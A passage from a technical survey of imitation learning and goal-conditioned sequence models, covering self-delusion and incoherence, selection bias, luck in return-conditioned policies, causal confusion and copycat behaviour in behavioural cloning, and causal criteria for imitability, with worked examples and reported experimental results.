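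The hidden variable here is the plan behind the later moves. A random player is equivalent to someone who picks one of the eight possible card sequences at random at the start and follows it. Playing a diamond first leaves four sequences, three of which lose. Differences in skill can have the same effect among real players. Suppose a chess archive contains 1,000 games in which someone gave up their queen early. In 950 of them, a beginner had blundered and lost, and in the other 50, a master had a plan and won. A model asked for winning moves will then avoid giving up the queen, even in positions where it could carry out the master's plan.

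Treating past actions as interventions would not help in the card game, because the mistake occurs at the first move, when the model has no past actions to misread. The mistake comes from asking for a win while assuming that someone else will play the remaining moves.

### Learning from its own wins

Douglas and colleagues propose a remedy: let the model play, keep the games it wins, and train it on those games. In the card game, the conditioned model always wins after opening with a diamond and wins half the time after opening with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that it opens with a diamond.

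| Policy | Odds of opening with a diamond rather than a heart | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 37.5% |
| Model asked for a win | 1:2 | 66.7% |
| After one retraining | 1:1 | 75% |
| After two | 2:1 | 83.3% |
| After three | 4:1 | 90% |

In general, each round multiplies the probability of an action by the chance of winning after it under the current policy, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to an optimal policy. Their theorem assumes a game with finitely many states, actions and steps, a fixed starting state, and a single win-or-lose reward that depends on the last state and action. The policy must depend only on the current state, and the original policy must give every action some probability in every state, because an action with probability zero stays at zero. Each retraining must also reproduce the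 conditional probabilities exactly, which would take unlimited games and a perfect fit.

The process the theorem describes can be slow. If one opening won 51% of games and another 50%, each round would raise the odds of the better one by only 2%, so doubling them would take 35 rounds.

To test the idea, Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They asked it for wins against an opponent that moved at random, then fine-tuned it twice on 10,000 of its own games. They repeated the experiment four times and averaged the results, scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. They measured incoherence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's moves when asked for a win and its moves when not asked for anything.

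| Model asked for a win | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Incoherence, moving first | Incoherence, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose, mostly in the first round. They rose even when the model moved second, although it had moved first in all the games used for fine-tuning. Incoherence fell after one round and rose again after two, and when the model moved first it ended higher than it had started. Douglas and colleagues point out that their theory predicts a fall only in the limit. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to think that the model played better *because* it became more coherent. (They also tested retraining on a padlock puzzle, as a cure for self-delusion.)

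This measure mixes coherence with skill, because a policy that would change if conditioned on winning could usually win more often. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, separate the two with the example of a mountain race. A runner can take a forest path, which leads to success with probability 3/4, or a ridge, which leads to a fork where one turn guarantees success and the other leads into a chasm. A model trained on random runners and conditioned on success gives the ridge a weight of 1/2 and the forest a weight of 3/4, so it takes the ridge 40% of the time. But the conditioned model would always turn the right way at the fork. If the weights reflected this, the ridge would have a weight of 1 and the model would take it 57% of the time. That policy is coherent, because its weights match its own later choices, but it isn't optimal, because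 it still takes the forest path 43% of the time.

Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining a model on its own behaviour reduces incoherence in this sense and increases its reward. They also show that, when actions have predictable results, retraining is equivalent to lowering a temperature parameter, which makes the policy favour likely successes more strongly. Developers can get a similar effect without retraining by having the model generate several attempts and keeping the best one.

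### Winners are a biased sample

A model asked for success imitates the records that ended in success, which is a form of selection bias. The rule is

P(a | s, success) = P(a | s) · P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

where s is the situation and a the action. The denominator is the same for every action, so the share of an action among the winners depends on how common it was and on how often success followed it.

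The first factor can hide a good action that few people tried. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses a bandit with two arms. In one version, the good arm pays out 90% of the time, but the recorded players chose it for only 10% of their pulls. They chose the bad arm, which pays out 10% of the time, for the other 90%. Winning pulls of each arm therefore make up 9% of all pulls, so a model asked for a payout pulls the arms equally often and wins half the time. Copying all the players would win 18% of the time, while always pulling the good arm would win 90%.

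The second factor, the success rate, depends on luck and on what the recorded agents did next, as in the card game. Luck becomes a problem for models that developers steer by asking for a particular total reward. The best known of these is the Decision Transformer, which reads a record as a sequence of situations and actions, with each step labelled with the reward still to come. During training, the labels are the rewards the agents went on to collect, but in use the developer enters the reward they want. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), developers generally ask for more than the theoretical maximum, although a target that is too high or too low usually makes the model perform worse.

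Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show what can go wrong even with a modest target. In their gambling game, a safe action always pays 1. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it loses 2.5 on average. The recorded players chose at random among the actions. Among the records that ended with exactly 1, two thirds contain the safe action and one third the gamble, so a model asked for 1 will gamble a third of the time. Its average reward is

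2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The safe action guarantees what the developer asked for, but the resulting policy loses money. More data of the same kind would not change this, because records of lost gambles are never labeled 1.

Asking a model for a higher reward makes its results worse when only a gamble can deliver that reward, as in the coin bet that Ortega and colleagues describe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states more generally that a model asked for a high reward favors actions with a high upper tail of rewards instead of a high average. Paster and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks, such as simulated walking robots and Atari games, hide this problem because they involve almost no randomness.

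### Taking the luck out of the target

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, a model can reliably reach a goal by being conditioned on it if and only if knowing that the goal was reached would not change the forecast of how the environment responds to each action. In the gambling game, a reward of 1 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble succeeded. A strategy's average reward passes because it does not depend on any one player's luck.

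Their method, ESPER, replaces the rewards in the labels with such averages. A network is trained to sort the recordings into clusters that help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's responses. ESPER then labels each recording with the average reward of its cluster. In the gambling game, each cluster would ideally contain a single action, so the gamble would be labelled −2.5 and only the safe action would be labelled 1.

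ESPER scored the full 1.0 in that game, compared with −0.02 for the Decision Transformer. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, it succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 57% for the Decision Transformer and 70% for a method that estimates the value of each action. Paster and colleagues warn that ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment and that its adversarial training can be sensitive to the settings.

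Yang and colleagues object that two different ways of playing can have the same average reward, and a model conditioned on that average may mix them. Their model instead conditions on a learned summary of what the agent went on to do. They train this summary to carry no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and action already provide. To act, the program draws many summaries, estimates the average reward of each, and uses the one with the highest estimate. On the two-armed bandit, the method came close to the best possible result. On a simulated frozen lake where the player sometimes slips sideways, it made little difference when the recorded players were good. When 70% of their moves were random, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation, while the new method still learned reasonable policies.

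These repairs correct for luck but not for hidden context. Yang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way in use as in the data, which is not true in the two-box game. The game's recordings show no sign of luck, so the method would estimate a 100% success rate for either box, when the actual rate is 50%.

### When selection can be undone

*Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) restates the condition that Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl derived in 2014 for recovering P(y | x) from a selected sample. Without further data or assumptions, recovery is possible if and only if y is independent of the selection given x. P(y | x) is then the same in the selected sample as in the whole population.

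In the bridge example, a developer who keeps only the footage of heavy traffic can still learn how drivers behave in heavy traffic, because the selection depends only on the situation. But if the developer deletes every crossing that ended in a skid, the remaining footage cannot be used to learn how risky it is to keep one's speed, because it contains no skids.

Extra data can help. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) distinguishes recovery from a selected sample alone from recovery with external data, and *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) likewise considers information from outside the selected sample. Rearranging the formula for winners shows how little may be needed:

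P(success | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, success) / P(a | s)

On the two-armed bandit, each arm accounts for half of the payouts, but the players pulled the good arm 10% of the time and the bad arm 90%. Dividing each arm's share of the payouts by its share of the pulls (50/10 and 50/90) gives the true ratio of their success rates, nine to one. For this calculation, the developer needs only the winning records and a count of how often players chose each arm overall.

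The same division in the card game gives a diamonds-to-hearts ratio of one to two, which is correct for random players but still favours the worse opening. Undoing the selection shows how well others did after each action, so it fixes neither incoherence nor confounding. For causal effects, *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes a two-step strategy. The first step uses the rules of causal graphs to rewrite the effect without any do(a), and the second checks whether each remaining probability meets the condition of Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl. If both steps succeed, the effect is recoverable, but some effects are recoverable even where the strategy fails.

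### One agent goes left, the other goes right

Suppose half of the recorded agents always go left and the other half always go right. A model trained on the records picks its first move at random, say left. If it conditions on that move, the probability that it is imitating a left-going agent rises to 1, and it keeps going left. If it instead treats the move as an intervention, that probability stays at 1/2, so its next move is random again. The chance that it goes the same way for ten moves, as every recorded agent did, is then 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. If both ways lead around an obstacle, a model that keeps switching may reach neither side.

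The same problem would affect Andreas's encyclopedia. If sets A and B had no statements in common, a network that treated each of its own statements as an intervention would write an article using only statements from A about once in a thousand tries, even though a third of the training articles were of that kind. In twenty questions, a model that didn't treat its own answers as evidence might name a bicycle as its object after saying that the object was alive.

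Conditioning works here because the model can't be wrong about the hidden variable. Suppose a program tossed a coin at the start to choose one of the two agents, then copied that agent to the end. It would produce exactly the same mix of sequences as the model that conditions on its own moves. No fact about the world determines which agent the model is imitating, so the model's first move can determine it. By contrast, whether the bridge is icy is a fact about the world that slowing down doesn't change.

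Kang and colleagues give similar advice to researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents. A short description fits many people, so two runs with the same description may produce people with different traits. Kang and colleagues regard these as different possible people, not as an error. To keep simulating one of them, the researcher has to add the traits that appeared in that person's run to the text the model reads next.

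Whether a model should stay with one agent depends on its purpose. Suppose half the writers in a corpus are experts who make a mistake in 5% of sentences, and the other half are novices who make one in 50%. After a single mistake, a model that conditions on its own output assigns a 91% probability to writing as a novice, and the probability of a mistake in the next sentence rises from 27.5% to 46%. This is right for a model meant to reproduce the population, in which mistakes cluster by writer, but it is a problem for a developer who wants an expert, because one random slip makes the model's later output worse.

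The same words can also carry both kinds of evidence. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a certain research paper and guesses "Maxwell". To stay consistent, it should continue as a speaker who has just named Maxwell. But the guess is no evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and a model that conditions on it also becomes more confident that Maxwell did, as in the example of the fast-food assistant and cheeseburgers. Treating the guess as an intervention would avoid this mistake but also discard what the guess implied about the speaker's style and character.

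If the imitator slows down at random on the bridge, it has no more reason than before to expect ice, but it may reasonably keep driving like a timid person. The original footage mixes the two relationships, since slowing in it is linked to both ice and timid drivers. In footage of the imitator's own driving, slowing would no longer be related to ice, but one cautious move could still predict the next.

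## Copied actions: wrong causes or covariate shift?

Latching can occur even when the record contains everything the demonstrator used, as in the brake-light example. De Haan and colleagues say that the model in that example treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause, while Spencer and colleagues attribute the error to covariate shift. The two groups also propose different fixes.

### More input, worse driving

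De Haan and colleagues tested imitators on five simulated tasks: a car that must rock its way out of a valley, a hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained two imitators with the same network design and the same demonstrations, but one also saw the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small symbol on the screen. Both predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly, and in Pong the imitator with the extra symbol predicted them better. But when the imitators performed the tasks themselves, the one with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other, or never caught up.

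De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained imitators to drive in a realistic video game. One version received the car's own past positions as input.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on unseen recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

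The collision counts varied widely, but all three driving measures favour the version with less information.

In de Haan and colleagues' explanation, what the expert driver saw and did a moment earlier affects everything in the present scene, including things the expert ignores, such as the lamp. It also helps to predict what the expert does next, so the lamp and the next action are correlated. This correlation holds in every recording of the expert, so a test on unseen recordings cannot expose the mistake. Once the imitator drives, its own actions switch the lamp on and off. De Haan and colleagues therefore want the imitator to learn P(action | do(situation)), meaning what the expert would do if someone set the lamp by hand.

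### One policy for every guess about the causes

Each of a situation's n features may or may not cause the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs, or about a billion for 30 features. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to cover them all. At each training step, a program draws a random string of n zeros and ones, blanks out the features marked zero, and gives the network the remaining features and the string. The network thus learns to predict the expert's action from any selection of features.

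The recordings cannot show which selection is right, so the method needs a little more information. It can get this in two ways:

- Trial runs: the program plays an episode with one selection of features and notes the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each feature adds to the reward, and the program favours the useful features in its next draw.
- Expert queries: the program finds situations in which the selections lead to very different actions, asks the expert what to do there, and favours the selections that agree with the answers.

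After tens of trial episodes on the valley car and the hopping robot, the method performed nearly as well as the imitators that had never seen the previous action. GAIL, which learns by acting until its behaviour matches the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes on the hopping robot. Using expert queries instead, the new method earned more reward than DAgger with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on the valley car and tens of thousands on the hopping robot. In Pong, the features the method selected included the ball and the paddles but not the symbol.

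Expert queries did not work on the Atari games, however, and the method depends on cleanly separated features. For the games, a second network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the valley car's three inputs, its reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They had also added the misleading feature themselves and left realistic settings to future work.

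### The copycat problem

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) looked for the same failure in tasks where the previous action was not an input. Their example is a recording of a driver who waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A model that always repeats the previous action predicts every step of the recording correctly except one, but on the road it would never move. The researchers expected copying wherever the expert's actions change slowly and a model can infer past actions from past observations, for instance by comparing two video frames.

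Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots whose sensors showed joint positions but not speeds. The imitators received two successive observations, which made it possible to infer the speeds but also the previous action. They then measured how well the last nine actions alone predicted the next one. In all six tasks, the imitators' actions were more predictable than the experts'. For the humanoid robot, the squared prediction error was 0.018 for the imitator and 0.69 for the expert. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

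In five of the six tasks, the imitators that saw two observations still outscored those that saw only one, so copying reduced the benefit of the extra information but did not cancel it.

As a remedy, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal features, and penalised the imitator whenever this succeeded. Because consecutive actions have a lot in common, they gave the second network the next action as input too. The penalty then pushed the imitator to discard only what the previous action didn't share with the next. They also limited how much information the features could carry.

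| Task | Plain cloning, two observations | With the remedy | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walking robot | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| Running robot | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

The remedy needed no queries or trial runs. On the humanoid task, it scored 671, compared with 4,963 for the expert. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet in tasks with camera images.

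A side result shows that prediction error can be a misleading measure of how well an imitator performs. On the hopping robot, using the second network without the limit on information made the imitator's error on unseen expert actions about ten times larger, yet the imitator's reward more than doubled, from 293 to 683.

### The reply: nothing is hidden

Spencer and colleagues object to the word "confounder". By the standard definition, a situation s and an action a are confounded only if P(a | s) differs from P(a | do(s)). De Haan and colleagues recorded every variable in their experiments. An expert who sees the whole scene will brake for a pedestrian whether earlier braking or a mechanic turned on the brake lamp. The two probabilities are therefore equal, and a model that learns P(a | s) for the complete situation has learned the correct distribution.

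Cloning therefore recovers the expert's policy if the data are unlimited, the demonstrations cover every situation, and the model is flexible enough. In the traffic light recording, a model that copies the previous action gets one step wrong, while a model that uses the light gets none wrong and so has a lower training loss. But the difference is a single step in a long recording, and a model with too little data or capacity may still copy. Its few errors then fall on the moments when the driver has to start or stop. Feedback makes them worse, because a mistaken press of the brake becomes an input that predicts more braking.

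A formula that Ross and colleagues take from earlier work by Kääriäinen shows how much worse. Suppose there are two possible actions, one of them is right throughout, and the imitator repeats its previous action except for a slip with probability ε at each step. After one slip it stays wrong until the next. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong actions is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

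With ε = 0.001, this gives about 5 wrong actions in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. On the expert's own recordings, the same imitator would make one mistake in 1,000 steps.

Spencer and colleagues also question the evidence. They cloned experts on seven standard control tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each, and mostly came close to the expert's score. On the hopping robot, for example, the clone scored 3,258 and the expert 3,554. They say that stronger optimisation and different models also gave reasonable results in experiments where others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak. This supports their diagnosis, although the scores on the standard tasks don't test the effect of adding the previous action to the input.

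### Three regimes and their error bounds

Cloning does not always succeed, so Spencer and colleagues ask when it fails and what it takes to fix it. Their benchmark is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and note the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations, and add the answers to the dataset.
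4. Retrain on the whole dataset and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the T²ε bound for cloning also limits how far its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove a bound of about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the situations collected during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The number of rounds needed also grows roughly in proportion to uT. If one mistake can put the car in a ditch for the rest of the run, u is close to T and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's.

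Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Can the model represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit the situations the imitator reaches? | Extra cost of cloning | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero | Enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least 1/C times as often as the imitator | Up to TCuε | A simulator |
| Hard | No | Some of them never | Up to T²ε | An expert who answers queries |

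For a run of 1,000 steps with ε = 0.0001, u = 1 and C = 20, the bound on the extra cost is 2 in the Goldilocks regime and 100 in the hard regime. If the policy's errors did not compound, the extra cost would be 0.1.

For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of methods that use the original demonstrations and a simulator but need no further input from the expert. In the simplest version, they run the imitator in the simulator and weight each demonstrated example by how often the imitator encounters that situation, divided by how often the expert did. If the imitator sits at a green light 20 times as often as the expert did, the few examples of an expert pulling away late count 20 times. The process repeats because the weights change with the policy. The imitator then falls short of the expert by at most Tu(ε + γ), where γ is the error in estimating the weights.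 However, ε is now the error after reweighting, and a limited model may not get it as low as before. They also acknowledge that ALICE has little room to improve on plain cloning in the standard tasks, where cloning already does well.

They concede to de Haan and colleagues that if the expert acts on something the record omits, the imitator will perform poorly even with infinite data. They still object that the proposed remedy needs an expert, as DAgger does, though with fewer queries. That objection applies only to the version with expert queries. The version with trial runs needs just a score for each run, which is arguably no more demanding than needing a simulator.

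### Robots in 2025 and 2026

*Workspace Models (2026)* still lists causal confusion and copycat behaviour among the risks of giving a robot a long history. Recent experiments show more clearly where these problems come from, and several combine one side's explanation with the other side's solution.

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to take a book from a shelf. The demonstrators pulled the target book out vertically if another book lay on top of it, and horizontally otherwise. Both strategies were equally common in the data, but each appeared more often with a particular background colour. Horizontal pulling was more common with the white background, and in front of that background the robot often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, causing that book to fall. The robot succeeded in 11 of 25 trials.

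Agia and colleagues then estimated how much each demonstration had contributed to success or failure in 25 trial runs. The estimates identified the horizontal pulls in front of white as harmful. Retraining on a rebalanced half of the demonstrations raised success to 84%. A rival method that compared successful and failed runs attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present but had not caused them.

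The bookshelf example fits both accounts. The robot relied on a feature that had no effect on the demonstrators' choice, as de Haan and colleagues would say. But the stacked book was visible, so nothing was confounded in Spencer and colleagues' sense, and changing the mix of examples fixed the problem.

Large pre-trained robot models have similar weaknesses. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, found that the open model OpenVLA predicted actions 36% less well after they moved a patch of light, and 32% less well after they moved a drawer handle. The light is the clearer case, since a robot may have good reason to look at a handle. Their fix leaves the model unchanged and runs it twice, once on the real image and once with the target objects painted out. It then chooses actions in proportion to

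p(a) × (p(a) / q(a))^α

where p is the prediction with the objects, q is the prediction without them, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the model gives "left" and "right" 50% each with the objects visible, but 80% and 20% with them removed, then α = 1 changes the choice to 20% and 80%. Across nine simulated tasks, this raised OpenVLA's average success from 16.8% to 25.3%.

*InSpire (2025)* also attributes poor generalisation to reliance on irrelevant visual features. In its tests, a small robot model succeeded in 83% of trials on familiar tasks but only 3.6% on new ones. Training the model to state first where the object lay relative to the robot raised success on new tasks to 13.6%. This is weaker evidence of wrong causes than the moved light, because a robot can also fail at a new task for lack of skill.

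### When history helps and when cloning succeeds

Some tasks require memory. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot enter the code 1112134 on buttons that changed places in every episode. The current image doesn't show how many digits the robot has entered, so the policy also received past images. They added a training loss for reporting the number of buttons pressed so far, and the policy became better at this on unseen expert recordings. In its own runs, however, its accuracy at reporting the number fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate at the task fell from 56% to 19%.

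Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled demonstrators show only a few of them. Their diagnosis is close to that of Spencer and colleagues, but their remedy resembles that of de Haan and colleagues because it withholds most of the input. People define the important events for each task, such as a button press. A vision-language model finds those moments, and the policy receives only those past frames. On real robots, this method's success rates were 70% higher than those of the best alternative.

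Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested whether a shortage of data is the cause. They wrote scripts that move a simulated robot arm much as people do and produce up to 200,000 steps per second, so they could train policies on a continuous stream of new examples. Policies that also saw the preceding states fitted the demonstrations better than policies that saw only the current state, but could perform worse. Neither overfitting nor a lack of recordings can explain this. Park and Levine leave open whether the policies copied past actions or encountered unfamiliar inputs more often because they had more inputs.

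The result rules out the simplest reading of "finite data", but it doesn't refute Spencer and colleagues. They require demonstrations that cover every situation, and Park and Levine deliberately kept their demonstrations narrow, as human ones are. Even unlimited narrow demonstrations can provide little information about what to do after an unusual mistake.

Experiments in the same simulator give some idea of when cloning works. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions, or half a second of movement, did much better. Committing gives errors fewer chances to feed back, but this can't fully explain the improvement, because a policy that chose a new action at every step from a slightly outdated observation also did well. Sobol Mark and colleagues found a related benefit in training. A policy that learned to predict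 50 actions ahead relied less on misleading parts of its history than one that predicted 10, even if it carried out only the first 10 of its 50 predicted actions before predicting again.

Park and Levine also multiplied some of the inputs by 10 or by 0.1, which doesn't change the information in them. The training and validation losses stayed almost the same, but the success rates differed substantially. Networks that agree on the demonstrations can evidently behave differently in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

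### When copying is part of the best solution

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, from November 2026, describes a case where more data does not remove the incentive to copy. A large robot model proposes an action b, and a human operator sometimes takes over and performs a different action h. A small network then learns the correction h − b, which the robot adds to the large model's later proposals. Giving the small network b as an input seems natural.

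The paper proves that the large model contributes nothing if its action, b, is an input to the correction network. The network's target is h − b, where h is the operator's full action. It can reproduce the "− b" part exactly by copying b and reversing the sign, but it still has to predict h from the images. Adding b back then cancels the copied part. For any training set, the best correction is the best clone of the operator, minus b.

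In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a small network that did not see b raised the success rate to 95%, while adding one that saw b lowered it to 40%.

The theorem supports de Haan and colleagues in one respect, because the shortcut belongs to the training objective and no amount of data will remove it. But copying b does no damage by itself. With enough corrections and a capable network, the result would be a good clone of the operator. The damage comes from training a small network to do the whole task from a handful of corrections, which is a shortage of data and capacity, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. The paper treats the choice between the two names as fairly unimportant.

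### Names and remedies

When everything is recorded, much of the dispute is about what "confounder" means. De Haan and colleagues apply the word to the previous moment because it influences both the lamp and the next action. Spencer and colleagues reserve it for cases where P(a | s) and P(a | do(s)) differ. Both agree that the imitator relies on a feature that predicts the expert's actions in the recordings but misleads the imitator once it acts. De Haan and colleagues also describe their problem as an effect of distributional shift.

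Reweighting the demonstrations and hiding past actions fail in different situations. Suppose the imitator brakes by mistake on an empty road, which no demonstrator ever did. ALICE cannot help, because there are no examples of this situation to reweight. A policy that ignores the lamp drives on, because the rest of its input is an empty road, which is common in the training data. In other tasks the expert does rely on past actions, for example to avoid switching back and forth between two options. Hiding those actions then removes information the imitator needs, whereas reweighting keeps it.

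The difference matters most when the record omits something the expert knew. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning (2026)* notes that methods for covariate shift change where they measure the imitation loss, but not the probability of the expert's action given what the imitator sees. In the icy bridge example, the probability of a second slowing would stay at 65% however much weight we gave to drivers who slowed once. But after the imitator has slowed at random, a driver who knew about the ice would slow with probability 26%. An imitator that uses the 65% is again treating its own action as evidence of ice.

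## The view that causal knowledge can repair fixed demonstrations

A developer who has fixed demonstrations but no expert to question can try to correct for hidden context by using knowledge of how the demonstrations were generated. Some methods use a causal graph of the recorded and hidden variables, and others use assumptions about the noise in the demonstrations.

### Matching an expert whose score nobody recorded

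Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim set out the basic theory in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, the source of the example of drone footage without tail lights. They assume that the data do not include the reward, a measure of how well the driver does. Without it, nobody can compute how a new policy would score, even from unlimited footage, but a developer can still aim to do as well as the expert. Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if the footage determines a policy π for which

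P(reward | do(π)) = P(reward)

in every world that fits the causal graph. The left side is the distribution of the reward when π chooses the actions, and the right side is its distribution when the expert does.

Plain cloning can miss this target. In the earlier bridge example, the recorded drivers skid on 2.6% of mornings. A clone without a radio slows down on 26% of mornings whether or not there is ice, and it skids on 6.4%.

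The test for imitability is a back-door criterion for policies:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves the action.
2. Look for a set of inputs, all available to the imitator before it acts, that blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert's performance is imitable if and only if such a set of inputs exists. The imitator then clones the expert from those inputs alone. If they block every path, anything else that influenced the expert had no further connection to the reward, so a random draw can replace it.

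In their numerical version of the motorway example, every variable is 0 or 1. Z is what the drone sees, and L is the tail light of the car in front. The human driver chooses action 1 if Z and L are equal and action 0 if they differ, which always earns a reward of 1. Whatever Z is, L is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so in the footage each action follows each value of Z half the time. A clone therefore acts at random and earns 0.5 on average, and no other policy based on Z does better. In the causal graph, a path runs from the action back through the tail light to the reward, and conditioning on what the drone records cannot block it.

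Suppose that the light influences the driver but not the reward. Without an arrow from the light to the reward, the path is gone, so an imitator can match the driver by cloning from Z even though it cannot see the light. Similarly, an imitator on the bridge could match drivers who slow down out of timidity, if timidity affects skidding only through their speed, but not drivers who slow down because they know about the ice.

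An imitator can do without one of the demonstrator's senses if its other inputs make up for it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of human drivers who react to car horns, which a car with only cameras cannot hear. In the paper's toy model, the positions of the surrounding cars determine when a horn sounds, so an imitator that sees all these cars can match the human exactly. Without side cameras, its average reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

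### An input that does harm

More information can also make an imitator worse. In one test, Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car in the left lane to the footage. The tail light ahead influenced both the human driver and the left-lane car, while the weather influenced both the left-lane car and the reward.

In this test, the left-hand car's braking partly reflects the weather, so a clone that uses the braking makes choices that depend on the weather, unlike the human. This dependence changes the reward. The clone's reward distribution differed from the human's by 0.2937, where 0 is a perfect match. Leaving out the left-hand car reduced the difference to 0.0018.

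### When the numbers allow what the graph does not

If the criterion fails, no policy works for every set of probabilities that fits the graph, but a policy may still work for the probabilities in the data. This requires a recorded variable that carries all of the action's effect on the reward.

On the bridge, suppose that the reward depends only on whether the car skids, and that the cameras record both skids and the speed on the bridge. Suppose also that slowing down prevents skids only by reducing this speed, and that ice affects the speed only through the driver's choice. The front-door formula then gives the effect of slowing down without any record of the ice:

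P(skid | do(a)) = Σ_w P(w | a) · Σ_a′ P(skid | w, a′) · P(a′)

Here w is the speed on the bridge and a′ ranges over both choices. The inner sum averages the skid rate at each speed over drivers who chose to slow down and drivers who did not, weighted by how common each group is. The data must therefore include some drivers who chose to slow down but still crossed fast, and some who did not choose to slow down but crossed slowly.

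With the earlier numbers, the result is 2% for slowing down and 8% for keeping speed. The imitator can match the drivers' 2.6% by slowing down on a random 90% of mornings, since 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.6%. It still cannot detect which mornings are icy, and it slows needlessly on most of the dry ones. If the drivers also cared about arriving on time, it would not match them.

### A reminder and a road sign

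When an imitator takes several actions in a row, the right inputs for one action depend on what it does at the other steps. Kumor and colleagues give an abstract graph that fits the following story. Before leaving home, drivers who hear the ice warning set a reminder on the dashboard. At the bridge, they slow down if the reminder is on. A road sign just before the bridge also shows whether there is ice, but the drivers never look at it.

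An imitator without a radio can only set the reminder at random, say on 20% of mornings. If it copies the human rule of obeying the reminder, it slows down on only 20% of icy mornings, because it treats its own guess as evidence about the ice. If it instead clones the human's slowing based on the road sign, it slows down on every icy morning, and wrong reminders no longer affect its driving.

The reminder would have been a good enough input for imitating the second action alone, as long as a human had set it, but no input would have been good enough for the first action alone. The two actions can be imitated together only because the second can be chosen without regard to the first, and only if the sign comes before the bridge.

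Kumor and colleagues therefore work backwards from the last action. They choose its inputs, redraw the graph with the imitator's inputs in place of the human's, and then move to the action before it. Each action must either pass the back-door test in the redrawn graph or have no remaining effect on the reward. They prove that imitation is possible if and only if some choice of inputs meets this condition at every step, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding one.

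They compared this with two simpler rules on four graphs, using 10,000 random models for each. The table gives the average gap between the expert's reward and the imitator's.

| Graph | Sequential criterion | Inputs the expert used, where visible | All visible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visible input is misleading | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| The expert ignored an input the imitator needs | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
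| A later action can make up for an earlier one | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| Imitation is impossible | Reports this | 0.19% | 0.19% |

The gaps are small, but neither simple rule is reliable. The first, though intuitive, fails when an input the expert never used is the imitator's only substitute for something it cannot observe.

### Gusts that outlast a single step

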